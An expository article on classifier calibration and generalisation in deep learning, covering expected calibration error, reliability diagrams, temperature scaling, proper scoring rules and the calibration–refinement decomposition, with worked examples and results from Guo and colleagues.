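# Calibration and generalisation in deep learning: whether one improves the other, and what calibration metrics measure

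## What calibration and generalisation mean

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most modern classifiers also attach a probability to each class. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the classifier is right. If a calibrated classifier gives 80% to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them are right. Generalisation is how well the classifier does on data outside its training set. Engineers want both, and researchers disagree about whether improving one improves the other. Part of the dispute is about evidence, but a good part of it arises because "generalisation" and "better calibrated" each cover several different things.

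### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a two-class network is given a photograph and produces a logit of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "cat" is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and the probability of "dog" is 0.12. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.88.

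In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) treat a language model as a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. They also note that calling a language model calibrated can mean either that its next-token probabilities are right or that its confidence in whole answers to questions is right.

### Calibration of the top answer and of the whole vector

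The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting and is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. On 15 occasions the forecast chance of rain was between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them (53%), so forecasts in that range were a little too low. Calibration describes a collection of forecasts rather than a single one, because rain on one day neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 45%.

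For classifiers, the commonest definition looks only at the top answer. It is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that set off the current wave of work on the subject:

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

In words: collect all the inputs on which the model has confidence c, and the share of correct answers among them should be c. A stricter definition covers the whole vector of probabilities. Writing f(X) for the vector that the model produces on input X, and Y for the true class, it requires

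P(Y = i | f(X) = p) = pᵢ, for every class i and every vector p

With three or more classes, a model can meet the first definition and fail the second. Suppose a model gives each of ten scans the same probabilities for three classes, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and six scans turn out to belong to the first class, one to the second and three to the third. The top answer has confidence 0.6 and is right six times in ten, so the model meets the first definition on these scans. It fails the second because the third class turns up three times as often as its probability implies. If the third class is a dangerous tumour, its probability is the number a doctor most needs. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that the right action in safety-critical work can depend on unlikely outcomes as well as on the most likely one.

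Classwise calibration checks the probabilities for each class separately. It is weaker than the full-vector condition and does not guarantee that the top answer is calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a set of 40 cases that is classwise calibrated, but in which top answers with confidence 0.4 are right only 35% of the time.

Researchers who write "calibration" without a qualifier usually mean the top-answer version, largely for practical reasons. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of labelled examples needed to tell a perfectly calibrated full-vector predictor from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, has 1,000 classes.

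Calibration, however defined, is relative to a population. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, imagine a classifier that gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, when the true rate among such patients is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. The classifier is calibrated at 0.9 when the hospitals are pooled in equal numbers, but not in either hospital alone.

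### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

Confidence is a continuous quantity, so two predictions rarely share exactly the same value, and nobody can compute the accuracy "at confidence 0.8734" from a finite test set. The usual way round this is to group predictions into bins. For each bin m, let n(m) be the number of predictions in it, acc(m) the share of them that are correct and conf(m) their average confidence. With n predictions in all, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

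ECE = Σₘ (n(m) / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Suppose a model makes ten predictions. Five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have confidence 0.6, and three of those are right. The first bin has accuracy 0.8, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The second has accuracy 0.6 and no gap. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

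The absolute value in the formula stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. If four of the five predictions at 0.6 in the example were right, average confidence over all ten predictions would be 0.75 and overall accuracy 0.8. The gaps in the two bins would be 0.1 and 0.2, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.15. If a single bin held all ten predictions, the ECE would be 0.05. This dependence on the choice of bins is one of several known flaws of ECE.

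Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced the measure in *Binary Classifier Calibration* for two-class problems, using ten bins. Their version compares the average predicted probability of one fixed class with the share of cases that belong to it. Guo and colleagues adapted it to the top answer of a classifier with many classes. The 2014 paper also introduced the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.1 in the first version of the example. Researchers have not agreed on a number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

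A reliability diagram plots this information with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a point or bar for each bin. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The original example would have one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.8). Diagrams for two-class problems often plot the probability of one fixed class instead of confidence. In those diagrams, an overconfident model's points fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, because its probabilities are too extreme at both ends.

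Readers can misinterpret these diagrams in two ways. The diagrams don't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful of cases. Many papers therefore print a histogram of confidence alongside. The position of the markers can also make perfect scores look miscalibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a negative case with a score of 0 and a positive case with a score of 1, sorted into two bins. Both scores are perfect, but markers at the bin centres (0.25 and 0.75) are each 0.25 off the diagonal. Placing each marker at the average score in its bin avoids this.

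### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can correct a network's overconfidence without retraining. The method, which Guo and colleagues brought into wide use for neural networks, divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. In the earlier photograph example, the logits were (2, 0) and the confidence was 0.88. A temperature of 2 changes the logits to (1, 0) and lowers the confidence to 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. If answers like this one had been right only 73% of the time, the new confidence would match the network's accuracy on them.

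The answer is still "cat", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. Temperature scaling therefore changes no answers and leaves accuracy the same. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, which approach an even split between the classes as the temperature rises. Temperatures below 1 give more of the probability to the top class.

To choose T, the engineer finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled data held out from training. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Mattei and Loureiro show that this search is easy because the loss is convex in 1/T, so there are no false minima to get stuck in. At the best temperature, the observed log loss equals the log loss expected if the model's own probabilities were true. An overconfident model has a higher loss than its probabilities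 imply, and raising T brings the two together. The method breaks down if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out data, which is a risk when that set is small. The loss then keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, and the fit drives every confidence to 1.

Users of language models know temperature as the setting that controls how random the text is. The operation is the same in calibration, but when generating text, a person usually sets the number by hand instead of fitting it to labelled data.

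### Four things called generalisation

The plainest sense of generalisation is test accuracy, the share of right answers on new data from the same source as the training data. Another is the generalisation gap: the error on test data minus the error on training data. People often use the two interchangeably, and they can point in opposite directions. Here are two invented image classifiers:

| | Network A | Network B |
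|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy on test images | 94% | 78% |
| Accuracy on corrupted test images | 74% | 70% |
| Generalisation gap | 6 points | 2 points |
| Drop from clean to corrupted images | 20 points | 8 points |

Network B has the smaller gap and the smaller drop, but it is less accurate on every set of images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* that choosing the model with the smallest gap can mean choosing one with lower accuracy.

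The corrupted images test generalisation in a further sense, performance under distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. Nakai and colleagues study a mild form of shift, in which the classes stay the same and only the quality of the pictures changes. A new hospital with different patients and scanners would be a harder case. Generalisation under shift can be measured as accuracy on the shifted data, as the difference between training accuracy and shifted accuracy (26 points for network A), or as the drop in accuracy from clean test data to shifted data (20 points).

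The remaining sense of generalisation is the value of a proper loss on test data. A proper loss penalises predicted probabilities, and its expected value is lowest when they match the true ones. Log loss and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, are both proper losses. Two networks can give identical answers and still differ on this measure, because it also depends on their confidence. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer has a log loss of 4.6 at confidence 0.99 but 0.92 at confidence 0.6. Calibration is already part of this measure, so asking whether better calibration improves generalisation in this sense is partly circular.

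Calibration can itself generalise well or badly. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) measure this as the difference between the ECE on the training data and the ECE on the test data, analogous to the gap between training and test error.

### Three things called better calibration

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues distinguished between building a calibrated model from the start and correcting the output of a finished one, which is called post-hoc recalibration. Post-hoc recalibration is easier to reason about because the network stays the same and only the mapping from its scores to its probabilities changes. Temperature scaling also leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Some other methods change a few predictions because they adjust each class separately and can reverse the order of the top two.

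An engineer might change how a model is trained, for example by adding a penalty for miscalibration to the training objective or by using stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights. This produces a different network, whose accuracy may be higher or lower. If calibration and accuracy both improve, it is hard to tell whether one improvement caused the other or the new training procedure caused both.

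The phrase can also describe a comparison between existing models. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Such a comparison can show whether more accurate models tend to be better calibrated, but it doesn't involve improving any model's calibration, and a pattern across models may come from something else they share, such as their architecture.

Three ways to be better calibrated and four senses of generalisation make twelve questions, whose answers can differ. For example, temperature scaling can lower the log loss on test data, but it cannot change test accuracy, the generalisation gap or accuracy under distribution shift, because it does not change which class the model predicts.

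The three main positions in the dispute relate calibration to different kinds of generalisation. Guo and colleagues treat calibration and accuracy as separate properties, because a change to a network can improve its accuracy but harm its calibration, and temperature scaling can then repair the calibration without changing the accuracy. Carrell and colleagues argue that models which generalise well, in the sense of a small gap between training and test error, are also well calibrated on test data. Wald and colleagues argue that training a model to be calibrated in several domains, such as several hospitals, makes it perform better in domains it was not trained on.

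## How a proper score combines calibration with discrimination

The expected value of any proper loss, such as log loss or the Brier score, splits exactly into a part for calibration and a part for discrimination, which is how well the model tells the classes apart. The split shows what better calibration can and can't do for a model.

### What makes a loss proper

Suppose the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster reports p. A loss is proper if, for every q, reporting p = q minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, present this as an incentive for honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is q expects to gain nothing by reporting another number. They write scores as rewards to maximise, whereas machine learning researchers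 usually write losses to minimise.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score of a single forecast is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast p does not affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A forecast that differs from q by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that this increase is the same whether the forecast is too high or too low, and for every q.

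The expected log loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The only minimum is at p = q, so log loss is strictly proper too.

The absolute error |p − y| is not a proper score. If y is 1 with probability q, the expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. If q is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.3. A forecaster who wanted a good score would round every probability to 0 or 1.

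ECE is not strictly proper either. On a single prediction it equals the absolute error between confidence and correctness, so it has the fault just described. On a large collection of predictions, true probabilities bring ECE to its minimum of zero, but so do many uninformative ones. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and assigns every case the overall class frequencies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a harder-to-spot version, in which every prediction has a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. If a classifier is right 94% of the time and attaches 0.94 to every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

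### Splitting the expected loss

A forecaster rarely knows the true chance of an event in each case, but the same algebra works for groups. Collect all the cases that receive the forecast p, and let c be the share of them in which the event happens. The average Brier score within the group is (p − c)² + c(1 − c). Averaging over all the groups, weighted by their size, gives

expected Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

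The first part is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the probability forecast for each group and how often the event occurred in that group. The second part is the refinement error, which is zero when every group contains only events or only non-events and highest when every group is an even mixture of the two. It depends on how the forecaster sorts cases into groups, not on the probability assigned to each group.

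The split works for any proper loss. Write L(p, c) for the expected loss of forecast p when the true rate is c. Then

L(p, c) = [L(p, c) − L(c, c)] + L(c, c)

The bracket can't be negative, because the loss is proper. Averaged over the groups, the bracket is the calibration error and the last term is the refinement error. This line is the core of Bröcker's proof for any finite number of classes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). For log loss, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and the last term is the Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

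A graph shows the two parts. Gneiting and Raftery prove that each proper score corresponds to a curve that bends in one direction only. For the Brier score, written as a loss, the curve is c(1 − c), where c is the true rate. It is an arch that rises from 0 at c = 0 to 0.25 at c = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at c = 1. The expected loss from reporting p is the straight line that touches the arch at c = p. Suppose a group of cases has a forecast of 0.9 and a true rate of 0.8. At c = 0.8, the height of the arch is 0.16, which is the group's refinement error. The height of the line is 0.17, and the gap of 0.01 is the group's calibration error.

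The arch also shows how poor discrimination increases the refinement error. If a forecaster merges a group with a rate of 0.8 and an equally large group with a rate of 0.2, the merged group has a rate of 0.5, and the refinement error rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Merging groups can never lower the refinement error, because the arch bends downwards everywhere.

Meteorologists worked out the split for the Brier score in the 1960s and 1970s. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved it for every proper score on yes-or-no events, and Bröcker's version extended it to more classes. Many papers use a three-part form that Allan Murphy published in 1973, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes out:

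Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall rate of the event. Resolution is the average squared distance between the group rates and b. Refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is fixed for a given set of cases, so any increase in resolution lowers refinement error by the same amount.

The calibration error in this split is like ECE but averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Foster and Hart (2023) note in *Calibeating* that each bounds the other, so if one shrinks to zero, the other does too.

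### Refinement error as the lowest loss after relabelling

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe the two parts in terms of what recalibration can achieve. Let f(X) be a model's output on input X, and let g be any function that replaces one output with another. Then

refinement error = lowest expected loss of g(f(X)) over all functions g

calibration error = expected loss of f(X) − refinement error

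The best relabelling function replaces each output p with c, the rate at which the event happens among the cases that received p, which reduces the calibration error to zero. No relabelling can lower the loss further, because a function of the model's output alone must give the same value to any two cases with the same output. Calibration error is therefore the part of the loss that relabelling can remove, and refinement error is the rest.

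DeGroot and Fienberg showed that someone with only a forecaster's predictions and track record, and no weather data, could remove the calibration error without changing the refinement error. Foster and Hart called the refinement score the "relabeling-minimum" of the Brier score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) added that the same relabelling is best for every proper loss, so nobody has to choose a loss before recalibrating.

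An engineer can also use this form to estimate both parts without sorting predictions into bins, by fitting a recalibration function on validation data and measuring the loss before and after. The loss afterwards estimates the refinement error, and the drop estimates the calibration error. A search over all possible functions would overfit a finite dataset, so Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling, which has only one number to fit. Any miscalibration that a single temperature can't correct is then counted as refinement error. They use the refinement estimate to decide when to stop training.

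Relabelling a model's outputs leaves refinement error unchanged as long as different outputs stay different, as they do under temperature scaling. Replacing every output with the overall rate of the event removes all calibration error, but it can increase refinement error because it merges all the groups into one.

The relabelling uses true rates, which become known only after the events. Foster and Hart's simplest method for forecasting in real time replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions with the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the past days with a forecast of 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. They prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration error, even if the weather follows no stable pattern.

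### Three forecasters on the same data

In a simple example, three forecasters predict an event that happens in half of all cases. The cases fall into two equally large groups, with true rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The first forecaster can tell the groups apart but is overconfident, and predicts 0.9 for the high-rate group and 0.1 for the other. The second is the recalibrated version of the first, and predicts 0.8 and 0.2. The third predicts 0.5 for every case.

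| | Overconfident (0.9 or 0.1) | Recalibrated (0.8 or 0.2) | Constant (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (Brier) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Refinement error (Brier) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Log loss | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| ECE | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and the log loss from 0.545 to 0.500. Accuracy stays at 80%, because a forecast that moves from 0.9 to 0.8 still means "yes", and one that moves from 0.1 to 0.2 still means "no". Removing calibration error always lowers a strictly proper loss, but it may not change accuracy.

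The reason is clearer when someone has to act on the forecasts. Suppose a doctor treats a patient when the forecast chance of illness is above some threshold, which depends on how bad needless treatment is compared with a missed illness. Foster and Hart (2026) show that every decision problem of this kind generates a proper loss. The calibration error under that loss is the doctor's regret, meaning how much worse the doctor does by taking the forecasts at face value than by responding optimally to the true rates.

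Accuracy corresponds to a single threshold, 0.5, at which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A doctor with a threshold of 0.85 treats a patient if the model predicts 0.9, but would not if it predicted the true rate of 0.8. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score gives equal weight to all thresholds. In this example, all of the calibration error of 0.01 comes from thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 and between 0.1 and 0.2. Recalibration corrects the decisions at those thresholds without changing any at 0.5.

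Relabelling sometimes changes accuracy. Suppose a fourth forecaster reverses the two groups, saying 0.2 where the rate is 0.8 and 0.8 where it is 0.2. This forecaster is right 20% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.52, the sum of a calibration error of 0.36 and a refinement error of 0.16. The refinement error is as low as the second forecaster's because the forecasts separate the groups equally well. Relabelling swaps the two forecasts and raises accuracy to 80%. Using the true rates can never lower accuracy, since they favour the likelier answer in every group, but it raises accuracy only if some forecasts were on the wrong side of 0.5. Most forecasts from an ordinary overconfident network are already on the right side.

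### The constant forecaster

The third forecaster is the standard example of why forecasts shouldn't be judged by calibration alone. DeGroot and Fienberg describe someone who predicts the overall rate of rain every day as "well-calibrated but clearly useless as a forecaster". Bröcker makes the same point about climatology, the meteorologists' term for the long-run frequency of each kind of weather.

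Such a forecast can score much worse than one that reports the true rates. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) give an example with true rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A constant forecast of 0.5 has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.16 higher than that of a forecast that reports the true rates. They call this difference information loss (others call it grouping loss), and recalibration cannot recover it.

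Foster and Hart use a starker example, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart also cite Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 proof that a person who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove expertise, and Foster and Hart conclude that a test of experts should use the Brier score.

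A change can improve calibration and still make the forecasts worse. Replacing the overconfident forecaster with the constant one lowers the calibration error by 0.01 but raises the refinement error by 0.09, so the Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.25. Unlike recalibration, this change discards the distinction between the two groups.

In a more extreme case, a predictor can become perfectly calibrated by losing all its discrimination. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) compares a predictor that gives 0.5 to two kinds of case with one that gives them slightly different values. If the two kinds are equally common, and the event never happens in the first and always happens in the second, a predictor that gives 0.49 to the first and 0.51 to the second is right every time. Its ECE is still 0.49, because it is severely underconfident. Giving 0.5 to both lowers the ECE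 to zero, but accuracy falls to 50%. The Brier score rises only slightly, from 0.240 to 0.25, because a refinement loss of about the same size replaces the calibration loss. Relabelling 0.49 as 0 and 0.51 as 1 would bring the first predictor's Brier score to zero, but no relabelling can improve the second predictor's score, because it gives both kinds the same value.

A change to a network's training can affect both calibration and resolution, so a fall in calibration error does not by itself show whether the loss has risen or fallen. Bröcker draws the same conclusion for forecasters in general, since one forecaster's poor calibration can outweigh another's poor resolution, or the reverse.

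### Proper losses can disagree about discrimination

Refinement error measures discrimination, but it differs from accuracy, and which of two models has the lower refinement error can depend on the loss. For example, the recalibrated forecaster from the table predicts 0.8 or 0.2, while a specialist classifies 30% of cases with certainty, predicting 0 or 1 for those and 0.5 for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their losses consist entirely of refinement error.

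| | Recalibrated forecaster | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 65% |

The recalibrated forecaster has the better Brier score, but the specialist has the better log loss despite being much less accurate. Gneiting and Raftery's account of thresholds explains why the two scores rank the forecasters differently. Log loss gives extra weight to thresholds close to 0 and 1, where only a nearly certain forecaster is of much use.

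The choice of proper loss matters less for calibration error than for ranking forecasts. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove that if the Brier calibration error goes to zero, so does the calibration error under every bounded proper loss, which excludes log loss because it can be infinite. They also construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts that the Brier score and another proper loss, the spherical score, rank in opposite orders.

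DeGroot and Fienberg call one calibrated forecaster more refined than another if adding random noise to the first's predictions could imitate the second's. The more refined forecaster does at least as well under every proper loss. The constant forecaster is the least refined calibrated forecaster, because anyone can imitate it by ignoring what they know. Neither the recalibrated forecaster nor the specialist can imitate the other, so proper losses can disagree about which is better.

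Proper losses and accuracy can also rank individual predictions differently. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, discusses a three-class example using a Brier score that sums the squared errors over all three classes. One forecast gives the classes 0.51, 0.49 and 0, but the second class is the true one, so the forecast is wrong and scores 0.520. Another forecast is right but has a higher, and therefore worse, score of 0.653. A forecast of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gets that score if the first class is the true one, because it barely favours that class over the others. Ahmadian works out the smallest extra penalty on wrong answers that would rule out such reversals, and notes that larger penalties bring the score closer to a count of errors.

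### A lower Brier score does not mean better calibration

Since calibration error is one part of the Brier score, people often treat the whole score as a measure of calibration. Lane lists it among the best-known calibration metrics and writes that lower scores mean a model is well calibrated. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, although it adds that the score also reflects accuracy. Hoessly lists treating the Brier score as a measure of calibration among five common misconceptions about the score in medical research.

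The three forecasters refute it. The overconfident one has a lower Brier score than the constant one (0.17 against 0.25) but worse calibration. A score of exactly 0 does imply perfect calibration, because neither part of the score can be negative. But perfect calibration does not imply a score of 0. The recalibrated forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and it still scores 0.16, because even perfect forecasts have a positive expected score when outcomes are uncertain.

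Comparisons between datasets are especially unreliable, as Hoessly shows with simulated patients. He fitted models of smoking and of osteoporosis to American health survey data, treated the fitted probabilities as the truth, and drew outcomes from them at random. Perfect forecasts of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168, while forecasts of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high for every patient had a median of 0.064. The biased forecasts scored better because osteoporosis was rare, affecting 7% of the people surveyed, and rare outcomes are less uncertain.

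Even on the same data, forecasts with equal scores can have different faults. In another of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. One set of forecasts was 0.1 too high throughout. In the other, each forecast was either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, decided by a coin flip. Both sets had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for perfect forecasts. The first set overstated the average risk by 0.095, while the second did not overstate it. The second set is close to calibrated. For example, a forecast of 0.5 comes equally often from true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so the event happens in half of those cases. Nearly all of the second set's extra loss is refinement error, whereas nearly all of the first set's is calibration error, which a downward shift would remove.

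A lower Brier score indicates better calibration when the two sets of predictions being compared have the same refinement error. This holds for one network's predictions on one test set before and after temperature scaling. If the predictions come from two separately trained networks, the difference in score could come from either calibration or refinement.

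## The case that calibration and accuracy are separate

Temperature scaling can change a classifier's calibration without changing its predicted labels. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. It misclassified 27.83% of the test images and had an ECE of 16.53%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.26%. A very low or very high temperature would make the ECE much worse. As the temperature approaches zero, every confidence approaches 1, so the ECE approaches the error rate of 28%. At very high temperatures, every confidence approaches 1 in 100 while accuracy stays at 72%, so the ECE approaches 71%. Good calibration therefore cannot be what makes a network accurate, because the same labels can go with an ECE of 1% or 71%.

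### Guo and colleagues' experiments

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. The dispute began twelve years later, when Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet made far fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

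They went on to test 19 combinations of network and dataset, including photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10%, or higher, before any correction. These are some of the results:

| Dataset and network | Test error | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
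| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| 20 News, averaging network | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters, averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The table has one column for test error because temperature scaling did not change it in any case. ECE fell in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was the Reuters news dataset, where ECE was already below 1%, though log loss still fell slightly.

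*Propagate, Then Sharpen* (2026) found the same pattern in classifiers that label the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. In a noisy setting, temperature scaling cut one classifier's average ECE over six datasets from 0.302 to 0.047 without changing its accuracy.

### Design choices that improved accuracy and harmed calibration

Guo and colleagues also looked for features of modern networks that might explain their overconfidence. They trained ResNets of different depths and widths on CIFAR-100. Larger networks could make fewer errors, but ECE grew substantially with size.

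Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training steadier, also slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration, whatever the other training settings. Calibration kept improving as Guo and colleagues increased the weight decay well past the setting that gave the highest accuracy.

These experiments show that a design choice can move accuracy and calibration in opposite directions, but not that it always does. Some later architectures are both accurate and well calibrated. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

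### Log loss can rise while test error falls

The same thing can happen within a single training run. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Log loss then rose again while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

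A network's log loss on test images can rise while its error rate falls. A network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, but that extra confidence increases the loss from each mistake on test images. Suppose a two-class network has confidence 0.9 in every answer and is wrong 29% of the time. Its log loss is 0.74. If its confidence rises to 0.99 and its error rate falls to 27%, its log loss rises to 1.25.

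An engineer can recover the probabilities without losing accuracy, although the phrase "at the expense of" suggests a trade-off. Temperature scaling cut the final log loss of a network of this kind from 1.116 to 0.861 and left its error at 24.91%.

### Why temperature scaling preserves accuracy and refinement error

If a model gives class i the probability pᵢ, temperature scaling replaces it with

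qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

This is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. Raising probabilities to a positive power keeps them in the same order, so the top answer and the list of the top five stay the same.

Refinement error stays the same because temperature scaling is reversible. Raising each qᵢ to the power T and dividing by the sum of the results gives back the original p, so scaling never merges groups of cases that had different outputs.

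Any change in expected loss must then come from calibration error. In the CIFAR-100 example, scaling lowered the ResNet's log loss from 1.498 to 1.044, so about 30% of its loss was miscalibration that one fitted number could remove.

### Temperature scaling can change which inputs have the highest confidence

The order of the classes on one input never changes, but the order of confidence across inputs can. Here are two predictions over three classes, before and after scaling with a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1:

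| | Original probabilities | Original confidence | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Input B | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The model is more confident about A before scaling and about B afterwards. The reason is visible if confidence is written in terms of the ratio of each other class's probability to the top one:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ (pⱼ / p_top)^(1/T)), summing over all classes except the top one

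For input A, the ratios are 0.98 and 0.02. Squaring reduces the first only to 0.96, so the runner-up stays almost as probable as the top class. For input B, both ratios are 0.54, and squaring reduces each to 0.29. Reordering needs at least three classes, because with two classes each input has a single ratio, and the input with the smaller ratio has the higher confidence at every temperature.

This is consistent with the proof about refinement error, which concerns the whole probability vector. Confidence is only one number from that vector, so uses that rely on confidence alone may still be affected. One example is selective classification, in which a system answers when its confidence is high and passes the other cases to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar three-class example, but argues that the effect matters only for a "vanishingly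 small subset of inputs". That estimate looks too low because it counts only inputs whose confidences are exactly tied at the fitted temperature. Any pair that changes places between T = 1 and the fitted temperature can end up in a different order.

Calibrating a model by temperature scaling does not change its accuracy, but it can change how well its confidence ranks its answers. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) shows this in a simple four-class problem, where multiplying all the logits by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4 left accuracy unchanged but altered the error rate among the cases the system accepted. A researcher could therefore make a confidence score look better or worse just by choosing the scale.

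### Recalibration methods that change labels

Other recalibration methods don't always preserve the predicted labels. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are fitted to held-out data. Each new logit is a mixture of all the old ones, so a different class can end up with the highest one. Dirichlet calibration applies the same kind of transformation to the log probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any choice of W and b that preserves the predicted label for every possible input gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling.

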